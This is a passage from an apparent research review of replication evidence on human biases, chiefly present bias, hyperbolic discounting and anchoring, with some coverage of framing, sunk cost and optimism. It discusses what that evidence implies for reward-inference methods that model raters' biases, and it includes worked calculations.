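Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested the first two claims on 13,629 people in 61 countries with about 76% of the world's population. The choices were hypothetical, with sums scaled to local incomes. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. The delayed sum then rose to as much as $750 for people who wouldn't wait and fell to as little as $505 for people who would.

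The researchers found discounting in every country. On a scale from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient), the average score was 10.3. Japan had the lowest national average, 7.1, and Argentina the highest, 14.1. Scores varied much more between individuals within a country than between countries.

Ruggeri and colleagues also looked for five patterns that conflict with steady discounting:

- Present bias means taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but preferring $550 in two years to $500 in one.
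- Absolute magnitude means being more patient about large sums than small ones.
- Gain-loss asymmetry means discounting gains more steeply than losses.
- Delay-speedup asymmetry means answering differently when the same choice is framed as a bonus for waiting or as a charge for getting the money early.
- Subadditivity means discounting two one-year waits more, in total, than a single two-year wait.

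Fifty-four percent of participants showed at least one of these patterns. Gain-loss asymmetry was the most common, at 40.1%. Absolute magnitude appeared in 13.8% of participants, and subadditivity, which had stricter criteria, in 10.7%. The rate for present bias was between 13.8% and 40.1%, so most participants did not show it.

This is very good evidence that people discount future money and decent evidence that a minority discount it at a falling rate. The test doesn't measure reversals, because no participant waited a year and chose again. It also can't distinguish the two curves, since both predict the present-bias pattern.

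### Meta-analyses of present bias

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019; journal version 2021) collects 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter b from 28 articles. In all the studies, people divided money or work between two dates instead of choosing one date or the other. The average b was about 0.95. It was 0.98 or 0.99 for money, depending on the statistical model, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work.

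Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, without restricting themselves to one method. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated b at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). They found a much stronger present bias for other rewards, with b at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for work fell between those for money and real consumption.

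These differences are large enough to change a prediction. With b = 0.938 and almost no other discounting, $110 tomorrow is worth about $103 today to a person, who therefore turns down $100 today and never reverses that preference. With b = 0.75, the $110 is worth only about $83, so the person takes the $100. The usual illustration of hyperbolic discounting therefore works for the average person only if money tempts people as much as other rewards do.

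Corrections for selective reporting matter most for work, where Imai and colleagues had only 24 estimates from nine studies. The less precise estimates showed more present bias, as would happen if researchers had not reported imprecise results that showed none. Three correction methods gave values for b of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99. The third, which extrapolates to a study with no sampling error, leaves almost no present bias. Cheung and colleagues found no evidence of selective reporting for rewards other than money, but that category includes food and health as well as work.

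The estimate for money has also changed. An earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), used 81 estimates in total and put b for money at 0.87 after correction. The newer figure implies half as much bias. In the earlier version, 57% of the estimates for money showed statistically significant present bias, 36% showed no significant bias and 7% showed the opposite. There were only 13 estimates for other rewards, of which 77% showed present bias and none showed the opposite.

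### Asking the same people twice

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, tested directly for preference reversals. For seven weeks, participants at the University of California, Berkeley, did tedious tasks that each took a little under a minute, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters or clearing rows in Tetris. In the first week, they divided the tasks between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates, so one task done sooner might replace more or less than one task done later. In the second week, on the day the first batch was due, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. They then had to carry out one of these decisions. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, so the pay didn't depend on when they worked.

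On average, the 80 participants in the main analysis planned to do 26.6 tasks on the sooner date, but cut this to 24.1 when the day came. This 9% reduction corresponds to a b of 0.888. Including a second round from later in the experiment lowered the reduction to about 6%. When the same participants divided money between dates, their b was 0.974.

Access to credit could explain why people show less present bias for money. A person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow has no reason to give up the extra $10 if they can borrow $100 today, however tempted they are to spend. Choices between dated payments may then reflect interest rates more than impatience. Participants in this experiment could not borrow or save work in the same way.

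Another explanation is that many experiments don't offer money soon enough. *How Soon is Now?* points out that researchers often delayed the soonest payment slightly to make the early and late payments equally convenient. Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies that paid people by the end of the session than in those that paid later the same day. But Augenblick and colleagues paid cash immediately and still found very little present bias for money.

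Present bias varies widely between people. Augenblick and colleagues classified 56% of participants as present-biased about work, while 29% showed the opposite pattern, taking on more work on the day than they had planned. For money, the figures were 33% and 17%. A person's b for work had almost no correlation with their b for money (−0.05). A reward model's estimate of present bias from someone's financial choices would therefore be a poor predictor of how they put off work.

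Augenblick and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to make the experiment more likely to follow their advance plan instead of their later decision. When this was free, 59% said yes, and people classified as present-biased were more likely to do so. This suggests that many participants regarded the advance plan as the better guide to what they wanted, which is useful evidence for reward inference. But participants generally would not pay for this commitment.

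The version of the paper published in 2015 includes a replication study. *External and internal consistency of choices made in convex time budgets* reports that participants often responded inconsistently to changes in the exchange rate, especially in that replication. This makes estimates of an individual's b less trustworthy, because they are calculated on the assumption that people understand the trade-off.

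In a longitudinal experiment in China, Cheung and colleagues found reversals for both money and food among 697 high school students from low-income families. When students decided on the sooner date itself, they took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on that date than when they decided in advance. Their present biases for money and food were moderately correlated, unlike the Berkeley participants' biases for money and work. Cheung and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have missed present bias for money because their richer participants had fewer problems with self-control.

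The way researchers pay participants may also hide some present bias. They usually ask many questions and act on one answer chosen at random, so each choice will probably have no effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding either two days ahead or just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to count. If this result replicates, the values of b in the meta-analyses understate how strongly people respond to an immediate reward they are sure to get.

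### A failed replication about deadlines

The deadlines study that a journal retracted in 2026 had already failed to replicate by April 2025. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, asked 124 people to find errors in three texts within three weeks. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some could set their own, and the rest had only a final deadline. The type of deadline did not significantly affect how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. An almost identical experiment with 120 people in 2024 gave the same result.

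About nine in ten people who could set their own deadlines did so, even though missing one cost them money, which fits the idea that people foresee self-control problems. The failure to replicate the benefit of deadlines isn't evidence against present bias because, in theory, deadlines don't necessarily help present-biased people. As Hyndman and Bisin explain, a deadline also stops people from waiting for a more convenient time to do the work.

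The replication also shows how hard it is to study procrastination over several weeks. Even participants with evenly spaced deadlines submitted only 52% of the tasks, whereas everyone in the original study apparently submitted all of them.

### Other explanations for the same choices

People may favor immediate money because they doubt that later payments will arrive. Someone who thinks any delayed payment has a 10% chance of failing, however long the delay, will make the same choices as a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with b = 0.9. They will also reverse their plans, because when the earlier payment comes due it becomes certain, while the later one remains doubtful. The reversals should disappear if people trust the experimenter.

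Experiments with money partly support this account. Augenblick and colleagues cite three studies designed to make payments reliable and equally convenient, all of which found almost no time inconsistency on average. They also describe an experiment in which James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger controlled the risk. When a sooner payment was certain and a later one had an 80% chance, people favored the sooner payment. When the chances were 50% and 40%, people seemed more patient, although the later payment was still 80% as likely as the sooner one. This suggests that people put a special value on certainty, which a model could misclassify as impatience.

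A different kind of uncertainty produces the exact curve 1/(1 + kt) without any reversals. Suppose a reward faces a constant daily risk of disappearing, but the person doesn't know how large the risk is. If their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the chance that the reward survives for t days is

the average of e^(−ht) over all possible risks h = 1/(1 + kt).

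With k = 1, this person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, just like a hyperbolic discounter. If both rewards are still available after 30 days, the person has learned that the risk is probably low. Their k falls to 1/31, so they value the $110, now a day away, at about $107 and wait for it as planned. Someone who saw only the initial choices could not tell this person from one who will take the $100 on day 30.

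Across the 61 countries, Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with higher inflation discounted more steeply but were less likely to show present bias. Such impatience can be sensible. If prices rise by 50% a year, $550 next year buys what $367 buys now, so it makes sense to take $500 today. The same reasoning applies to a choice between one year and two years, so steady inflation can make people very impatient without making them present-biased.

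Subadditive discounting is an alternative explanation for older findings. Suppose a person discounts a reward by 20% for any one-year wait and by 30% for any two-year wait. Two successive one-year discounts would reduce the reward by 36%, more than the 30% for the undivided wait. The yearly discount appears to fall from 20% to 16% as the wait gets longer, which looks hyperbolic. But the person applies the same 20% discount to next year and the year after, so a choice between rewards one year apart never reverses as the rewards get closer.

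As Augenblick and colleagues note, psychologists have often compared waits of different lengths that all start now. Such comparisons can't distinguish a hyperbolic discounter from a subadditive one. The present-bias question in the 61-country study avoids this problem by comparing two one-year waits. Only 10.7% of participants in that study showed subadditivity, so it is unlikely to explain most departures from steady discounting, although the study's strict criteria may have missed some cases.

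The economists Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea attribute the hyperbolic pattern to the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth. The argument resembles Oprea's about lotteries. Suppose someone would discount money by 2% a month if they calculated carefully, but their quick estimates fall halfway between the carefully calculated value and $60. They would value $100 in one month at $79 and $100 in twelve months at $69. They would appear to discount by 21% a month over the short wait and 3% a month over the long one, although careful calculation would lead them to use 2% for both.

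This account can also explain reversals, because a payment available now requires no calculation. But if it is right, people should reverse less often when someone does the arithmetic for them, and they would have no particular reason to seek commitment. It therefore explains choices about money more convincingly than the shift in the Berkeley experiment, where participants used the same sliders both times and those who put off work tended to want commitment.

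People may also put off work because they were too optimistic when they planned it, perhaps expecting more free time or easier tasks. In an experiment on real work, Zachary Breig, Matthew Gibson and Jeffrey Shrader gave participants information about their own past choices. The participants' responses ruled out present bias as the only source of their reversals and were consistent with optimism. If optimism is the cause, reversals should become less common as people learn from experience.

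| Explanation | Choices made in one sitting | When the day comes |
|---|---|---|
| Curve 1/(1 + kt) | Discount rate falls steadily with delay | Reversal, often before the reward is available |
| Present bias (b below 1) | Extra discount on anything not immediate | Reversal only when a reward is immediate |
| Same doubt about all later payments | Same as present bias | Reversal, unless people trust the payment |
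| Unknown risk of losing the reward | Same as 1/(1 + kt) | No reversal if people learn from the wait |
| Subadditive discounting | Discount rate seems lower for longer waits | No reversal if the gap between rewards stays the same |
| Difficult calculation | Discount rate seems lower for longer waits | Possible reversal, less common with help |
| Optimism about future work | No falling discount rate needed | Reversal until people correct their expectations |

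The reason a person abandons a plan affects what a reward model should infer. If temptation makes them abandon a plan to work, the plan is better evidence of what they value. If they abandon it because the work was harder than they expected, the later choice is better informed. A method with hyperbolic discounting built in would treat the plan as the better evidence in both cases.

### Support for present bias but not for the exact curve

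Researchers have found discounting wherever they have looked for it. Experiments with work and food have repeatedly found preference reversals, including some experiments that followed the same people over time. For money, reversals are weak or absent in several careful studies but clear in a sample of Chinese students. A reward model should therefore allow for present bias without assuming it in every choice, especially in choices about money.

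The average b, the weight people give future rewards relative to immediate ones, is probably between 0.94 and 1 for money, around 0.9 for work and around 0.75 for other rewards combined. The figure for work is uncertain because one correction almost eliminates the bias. All these values are too high to explain why a smoker would accept a harm worth 10 in ten days for an immediate pleasure worth 3. If any further discounting over the ten days is negligible, this person would smoke only if b were below 0.3.

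Assuming too strong a discount can therefore badly distort the inferred values. Suppose the smoker plans a month ahead to stop but smokes when the time comes, and the pleasure is again worth 3. With k = 1 per day, the harm could be worth anything from about 4 to 33, but with b = 0.75 it has to be between 3 and 4. A method that used the steeper curve could therefore estimate that the harm far outweighs the pleasure, when under the milder bias the same behavior would mean that the two nearly cancel out.

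Present bias is common but far from universal. Just over half of the Berkeley participants showed it in choices about work and a third in choices about money, as did a minority of people in the 61-country study. Some of the 29% who did more work than planned may have answered inconsistently, but a model that requires k to be positive can't represent any real bias in that direction. The cause is also unsettled. The demand for commitment suggests that temptation is part of the cause, while doubts about payment, difficult arithmetic and optimism probably each explain some of the choices.

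The exact curve 1/(1 + kt) has much less support than present bias in general. Most of the meta-analytic evidence comes from studies that fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula, so it can't confirm the hyperbola, and the Berkeley results count against it. With b = 0.888 and dates a week apart, the hyperbola would need a k of about 0.07 per day to produce the observed shift in work. Work two weeks away would then get 25% less weight than work one week away, so people planning ahead should already have pushed much of it to the later date. Augenblick and colleagues instead estimated a daily discount factor of 1.000, with a margin of error that allows a difference of only about 5% over a week. Participants were almost indifferent between two future dates and became impatient when one of them was today. Over a few weeks, a separate penalty on everything that isn't immediate describes their choices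 better than the hyperbola does, though one experiment with 80 people can't rule out the hyperbola for longer delays.

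## Replications of anchoring and other biases used in reward learning

Anchoring replicates very well when people first consider the anchor as a possible answer. A number they just happen to see has little or no effect, and the results for prices fall in between. Psychologists call all three anchoring, so a reward model that assumes anchoring could be relying on a very large effect or on one that failed to replicate.

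### Estimates of unknown quantities

In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw the number 10 and 45% for people who saw 65.

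Later experiments mostly put the number in the question instead of using a wheel. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes one from 1995, in which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman asked some people whether the Mississippi River was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and asked others the same question with 2,000 miles. The median estimates were 300 miles in the first group and 1,500 miles in the second. The river is 2,320 miles long.

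These figures give a rough value for w, the weight on the anchor in the weighted-average formula. If the two groups would otherwise have given the same answers, w is the gap between their answers divided by the gap between the anchors, or 1,200/1,930 = 0.62. The formula then implies that people would have guessed about 680 miles without an anchor.

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four of the 1995 questions as part of a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. The questions were about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day. Anchoring was statistically significant for all four questions in every sample.

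Klein and colleagues report four effect sizes of 1.17, 1.79, 2.23 and 2.42, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 1.17 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the high anchor gives a larger answer than a randomly chosen person who saw the low one about 80% of the time. For a d of 2.42, the figure is about 96%.

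The original study found a d of 0.93. The larger effects in the replication don't necessarily mean that anchoring has become stronger since 1995, because the original figure is an average over 15 questions and comes from a different experimental design. Some answers to the anchoring questions were also so erratic that Klein and colleagues had to revise their planned analysis, and d depends on how researchers treat extreme answers. The effects varied a lot between samples, especially for the Chicago question. Klein and colleagues suggest that some samples knew more about the subject, which would make them less reliant on the anchor.

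The newest large meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* by Schley and Weingarten, collects 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884) on a scale almost identical to d, and it remains large after corrections for publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Schley and Weingarten report weaker or absent effects for random anchors, for anchors on a different scale from the answer, for numbers seen in passing, and when people have a financial incentive to be accurate. The average is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of anchoring in any particular reward model.

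### Random prices and willingness to pay

Reward inference depends on what people want, which estimates of river lengths don't measure. The most relevant experiments are those Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003. In the first, 55 business students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars. For each of six products, they said whether they would buy it at that price, then stated the most they would pay. They had a reason to answer honestly because they could end up having to buy a product. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

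Ariely and colleagues wrote that their results "challenge the central premise of welfare economics that choices reveal true preferences". Reward inference relies on the same premise. If two random digits can more than triple what a keyboard is worth to someone, it isn't clear that there is a stable value to infer.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, could not reproduce the original anchoring result. They used products similar to those in the original study and had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, generate random numbers on a computer. In one experiment, 79 students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each product. The correlation between the random number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study, and only the correlation for a calculator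 was significant. In another experiment, 78 students stated the most they would pay, and all six correlations were slightly below zero. They also found no anchoring when people priced lotteries.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper. Participants listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched noise and said whether they would listen again for either 10 cents (the low anchor) or 50 cents (the high anchor), depending on their group. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again. In the original, the average was 39.8 cents after the low anchor and 59.6 cents after the high one. In the replication, with 116 students in Bologna, the averages were 19.6 and 25.2 cents. The standardized effect fell from 0.94 to 0.26 and was no longer significant.

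This is weaker evidence against anchoring than it may seem. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the experiment can't distinguish no effect from a sizable one, since the confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.71. They add that nearly half of the Bologna students' answers were 10 cents or less. Answers that low have little room to fall, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents would hide a difference between 3 and 6 cents. On the other hand, the result depended on capping answers above a dollar, as the original study had done, and without the cap the two groups' averages were practically the same. Maniadis and colleagues themselves say that one small experiment should not settle the matter.

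Yoon and colleagues tried to explain why the results for prices conflicted. The original study had used social security numbers in a class, while Fudenberg and colleagues had used random numbers in a laboratory. Yoon and colleagues tested all four combinations of number type and setting with 116 students and real purchases. Anchors significantly affected five of the six prices. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents (95% confidence interval 12 to 26), which makes w about 0.19. In a second study, with 82 students, w was 0.23. A third study still found anchoring when each person saw a different random number for every product, a design meant to keep any single number from being especially memorable.

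Neither the type of number nor the setting had a significant effect, but the first study was too small to rule out a difference. The estimated gap in w between the two types of number was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.15, which is nearly as large as w itself. The disagreement with Fudenberg and colleagues therefore remains unexplained.

Yoon and colleagues then pooled their results with those of earlier studies and found that anchors affected willingness to pay, with no sign that selective publication had produced the effect. The effect was larger when the anchors fell within the range of prices people might pay. If nobody would pay more than $20 for a book, anchors of $25 and $50 both seem high, so comparing them shows little of the effect.

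Ariely's retracted paper on deadlines reported different experiments from the 2003 study of anchored prices. The evidence for anchored prices also no longer depends on the 2003 data, because Yoon and colleagues and a Swedish team found the effect independently.

The effect of anchors on prices is less certain when the money is real. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* states its conclusion in its title, and Yoon and colleagues mention two field experiments with real payments in which anchoring was weak or absent. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis also found smaller effects in studies with incentives. However, an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives made no clear difference. The experiment is better evidence about incentives than the comparison between published studies,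 because studies with incentives also tend to differ in other ways.

### Numbers seen in passing

In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that a number can affect people's judgments even when they aren't asked about the number. They told 207 people about a new phone and asked what percentage of its sales would be in the United States. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17. The effect was modest (d = 0.30), and its confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.58 nearly included zero.

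In *Many Labs 2* (2018), a larger successor to Klein and colleagues' project, 6,826 people answered a version of this question. The average answer was 49.9% for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17 (d = 0.04, confidence interval −0.01 to 0.09). Critcher and Gilovich had used paper questionnaires in case the number keys on a keyboard interfered with the effect. At the 11 sites that also used paper, the average was slightly lower for the P97 than for the P17, the opposite of the predicted effect.

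*Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks et al., 2020) reports three more studies. One of the original claims was that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues found no significant effect of such names, but they did find strong anchoring when people had to compare the answer with a number before estimating it. Since both results came from the same research, careless participants or an insensitive measure are unlikely to explain the failure to replicate.

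An earlier meta-analysis put the effect of incidental numbers at d = 0.40 after correcting for publication bias. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a blog post, recalculates it using only the test behind each study's main claim. Small studies then show much larger effects than big ones, and the corrected estimate is close to zero. Strong evidence remains from one study of auctions of 1,477 classic cars, in which the price of the previous car affected the price of the next, with a d of about 0.2. But bidders had just been paying attention to that price, which was for the same kind of item.

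### Why the results differ

The table converts the main results to values of w. These values are approximate because the first row uses medians and the last two rows treat a number in a name as a percentage.

| Judgment | Anchors | Answers | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Mississippi | 70 or 2,000 miles | 300 and 1,500 miles | 0.62 |
| Payment for hearing a noise (2003) | 10 or 50 cents | 39.8 and 59.6 cents | About 0.5 |
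| Payment for hearing a noise (Maniadis and colleagues) | 10 or 50 cents | 19.6 and 25.2 cents | 0.14 |
| Price of consumer products (Yoon and colleagues) | $0 to $99 | 19 cents more per dollar of anchor | 0.19 |
| Sales of a phone (2008) | P17 or P97 | 51.9% and 58.1% | 0.08 |
| Sales of a phone (*Many Labs 2*) | P17 or P97 | 49.0% and 49.9% | 0.01 |

The strongest effects come from experiments in which people compare the anchor with the answer. According to one theory, this comparison makes them think of reasons the anchor might be right, which they still have in mind when they give their own estimate. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment on the average price of a German car, in which people recognized words like "Mercedes" faster after a high anchor and words like "Golf" faster after a low one. Seeing the number 97 in a phone's name, however, gives people no reason to consider whether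 97% of its sales will be American.

On this account, incidental anchoring is more like behavioral priming, the idea that a passing cue changes later behavior without deliberate thought. Klein and colleagues tested two priming effects alongside anchoring. Seeing an American flag was supposed to make people more conservative, and seeing money was supposed to make them more supportive of the existing social system. The effect sizes were 0.03 and −0.02.

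Tversky and Kahneman instead proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust toward a plausible answer, but stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for this one-way movement and recommends abandoning the current version of the theory. Anchoring also disappeared in two of its studies, in which people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. Most raters compare chatbot answers by choosing between two, so the large effects on numerical estimates may not carry over to these comparisons.

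People may also treat the anchor as information. Someone who is asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles could reasonably suppose that the number is in the right region. If their own guess and the anchor both have bell-shaped errors, Bayes' rule gives exactly the weighted-average formula, with

w = (variance of own guess) / (variance of own guess + variance of anchor).

Suppose a person's own guess is 40, give or take 20, and they think the anchor of 80 is accurate to within about 40. Then w is 400/(400 + 1,600) = 0.2, and they should say 48. This would explain why knowledge weakens anchoring, since it reduces the variance of a person's own guess, and why obviously random numbers have less effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Yoon and colleagues' studies drew their numbers from a deck of cards and still followed them to some extent. *A Metastudy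 on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports stronger effects when people had something else to keep in mind, which also suggests a lapse in thinking.

Correcting for anchoring would discard part of a rater's judgment if the anchor was a trusted colleague's score, but not if it was a random number.

### A formula for anchored ratings

None of the reward inference methods compared earlier contains a formula for anchoring. Horter and colleagues come closest because their test data includes anchoring, but their method only lowers β for ratings that look biased and doesn't estimate what those ratings would have been without the anchor.

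The weighted average could easily be turned into such a formula. Suppose a rater scores answers one after another, and each score is pulled toward the previous one:

score = (1 − w) × unanchored score + w × previous score.

The unanchored score is (score − w × previous score)/(1 − w), where w is the weight on the previous score. If a rater gives one answer an 8 and the next a 5, the second answer's unanchored score is 4.97 when w is 0.01, 4.3 when w is 0.19, and 0.1 when w is 0.62. All three values of w come from published experiments on "anchoring", and the largest would turn an average answer into a terrible one.

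Comparisons between two answers are much less sensitive to this kind of anchoring. If the rater's score for the first answer pulls the score for the second toward it, the gap between them shrinks to 1 − w times its true size but never changes sign. In the Boltzmann rule, this has the same effect as replacing β with β(1 − w). The same is true if an outside number pulls both scores equally. In both cases, lowering β, as Horter and colleagues do, is the right correction, but it doesn't work if an anchor affects only one of the answers, since that can reverse the preference. For example, if the answers are worth 6 and 7 but the rater has seen someone else give the better one a 2, a w of 0.3 lowers the better answer's score to 5.5, below the other answer's 6.

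A developer might prefer to estimate w separately for each rater, as some methods do with discount rates. But *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* reports that tests of how strongly each person anchors are too noisy to do this well. This is consistent with the huge average effects, because when nearly everyone shows an effect to a similar degree, random measurement error easily hides the small differences between people. Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner called this general problem the "reliability paradox" in 2018. One w for all raters in a given task may therefore work better than a separate one for each person.

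### Gambler's fallacy, framing and sunk cost

Klein and colleagues also tested three other biases that appear in work on reward learning. To test the gambler's fallacy, they asked participants to imagine entering a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. Participants guessed that he had been rolling for longer if he rolled three sixes than if he rolled two sixes and a three. The effect was almost as large as in the original study. But this is a backward-looking version of the fallacy. In the usual version, people expect a coin to land tails because it has just landed heads several times, and someone could make one mistake without making the other.

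The framing question came from Tversky and Kahneman's work on prospect theory. It describes a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original study, most people preferred the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although the options were the same. The effect was about half as large in the replication.

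*Many Labs 2* replicated a different framing effect, in which people are more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. In the original 1981 study, 68% were willing to travel for the cheap item and 29% for the expensive one. In the replication, with 7,228 people, the figures were 49% and 32%. Both framing effects are real, but a method that took its numbers from the original studies would greatly overestimate how inconsistent people are.

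In the sunk cost test, participants imagined holding a ticket to see their favorite football team on a freezing day. They were slightly more likely to say they would go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The effect replicated at about its original size, although the original result was only marginally significant and the effect was significant in just half of the 36 samples. An effect this small often isn't significant in a sample of 80 or 100 people.

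### Errors of probability and confidence

Horter and colleagues illustrate the conjunction fallacy with Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. This result replicates easily, but researchers disagree about its cause. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people don't interpret "probable" in its mathematical sense, and that far fewer make the mistake when asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. If they are right, some raters who choose the "biased" answer have understood the question differently.

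Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill, yet many people give a figure closer to 90%. In a 1996 review, Jonathan Koehler concluded that people usually take base rates into account, but how much depends on how the problem is presented. A formula for human judgment that ignored base rates entirely would therefore overstate the bias.

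In 2008 Don Moore and Paul Healy separated overconfidence into three biases: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. The first two often move in opposite directions. On a hard test, people tend to overestimate their score but think they did worse than others, and on an easy test the pattern reverses. A single overconfidence parameter would therefore have the wrong sign in some tasks.

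### Optimism, control and duration

Much of the evidence for optimism bias comes from a task in which people estimate their own risk of some misfortune, learn the average risk, and then estimate again. In 2011 Tali Sharot and others reported that people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad. Punit Shah and others objected in 2016 that people with no bias can produce this pattern.

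Suppose the average risk is 40%, and two people each have good reason to think their own odds are half the average. One believes the average is 60%, so they put their own risk at 43%. The other believes it is 20%, so they put theirs at 11%. When they learn the true average, under Bayes' rule both should revise their own risk to 25%. The person with good news then moves 18 points and the person with bad news only 14, although each was wrong about the average by 20 points and neither is optimistic. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the effect persists in tests designed to exclude this artifact, so the dispute remains open. The dispute doesn't directly concern the earlier study that Chan and colleagues cite, which was about how people imagine future events, but it weakens the case for building optimism into a model of how people learn.

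The illusion of control has better support. A 2013 meta-analysis by Simona Stefan and Daniel David found that people in experiments generally overestimate their influence over chance events. But most of these experiments measure how much control people feel they have, so they don't show that people distort every probability the way Chan and colleagues' formula requires.

Duration neglect also replicates. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Balca Alaybek and others found that the length of an experience has almost no effect on how people rate it afterward, while its peak (the most intense moment) and its end have a strong effect. Chan and colleagues' formula includes the peak but gives no special weight to the end. The average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and the end did, so the data support ignoring duration more clearly than they support keeping only the peak.

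| Bias | Evidence | Result | Main doubt for a bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Klein and colleagues | d = 0.61 (originally 0.69) | Tests a backward-looking version |
| Framing, disease problem | Klein and colleagues | d = 0.60 (originally 1.13) | Original size too large |
| Framing, $5 saving | *Many Labs 2* | Odds ratio 2.06 (originally 4.96) | Original size too large |
| Sunk cost | Klein and colleagues | d = 0.27 (originally 0.23) | Small effect |
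| Conjunction fallacy | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | Recurs, but depends on wording | May reflect a different reading |
| Base-rate neglect | Koehler | Partial neglect | Varies with presentation |
| Overconfidence | Moore and Healy | Three separate effects | Direction depends on difficulty |
| Optimism | Sharot and others; Shah and others | Disputed | Unbiased people can show the same pattern |
| Illusion of control | Stefan and David | Recurs across experiments | Formula largely untested |
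| Duration neglect | Alaybek and others | Recurs across experiments | Formula leaves out the end |

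## What theory says about inference with a wrong bias model

The meta-analyses leave a wide range of plausible strengths for loss aversion and discounting, and some people show neither. A method that corrects for a bias has to pick a strength or estimate one. Two calculations with invented benefits and harms illustrate how much the choice matters.

### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose a person is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of a benefit worth 100 or a harm of unknown size. If the value curve is straight and the method treats loss aversion as a mistake, indifference means λ times the harm equals 100, so the method infers a harm of 100/λ.

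| Assumed λ | Inferred harm |
|---|---|
| 2.25 (Tversky and Kahneman) | 44 |
| 1.955 (Brown and colleagues) | 51 |
| 1.31 (Walasek and colleagues) | 76 |
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 100 |

If the person isn't loss averse, the harm is worth 100, and a method that assumes 2.25 gives it less than half its proper weight. A system using this method would accept a gamble with equal chances of that harm and a benefit of 60, although the person would lose 20 on average. Ignoring loss aversion causes an equally large error in the other direction if the person's λ is 2.25. A developer who couldn't tell which was true might assume 1.5, which puts the harm at 67 and limits the error to a factor of 1.5 either way. But the error would be larger for some loss-tolerant people, such as someone with a λ of 0.57, for whom the harm is 175.

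Suppose a person chooses a good that arrives in ten days as often as an immediate good worth 1. Under the curve 1/(1 + kt), the delayed good must be worth 1 + 10k, which is 11 if k is 1 per day, 3.5 if k is 0.25, and 1 if the person doesn't discount at all. A method that sets k = 1 would trade ten immediate goods for the delayed one, even for a patient person who values the delayed good the same as a single immediate one. Under the quasi-hyperbolic formula with b = 0.938 and no other discounting, the delayed good is worth only 1.07.

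The error from a wrong k also grows with the delay, while the error from a wrong λ remains a constant factor. For a good that arrives in 100 days, the three values of k imply factors of 101, 26 and 1.

### The same behavior from different values

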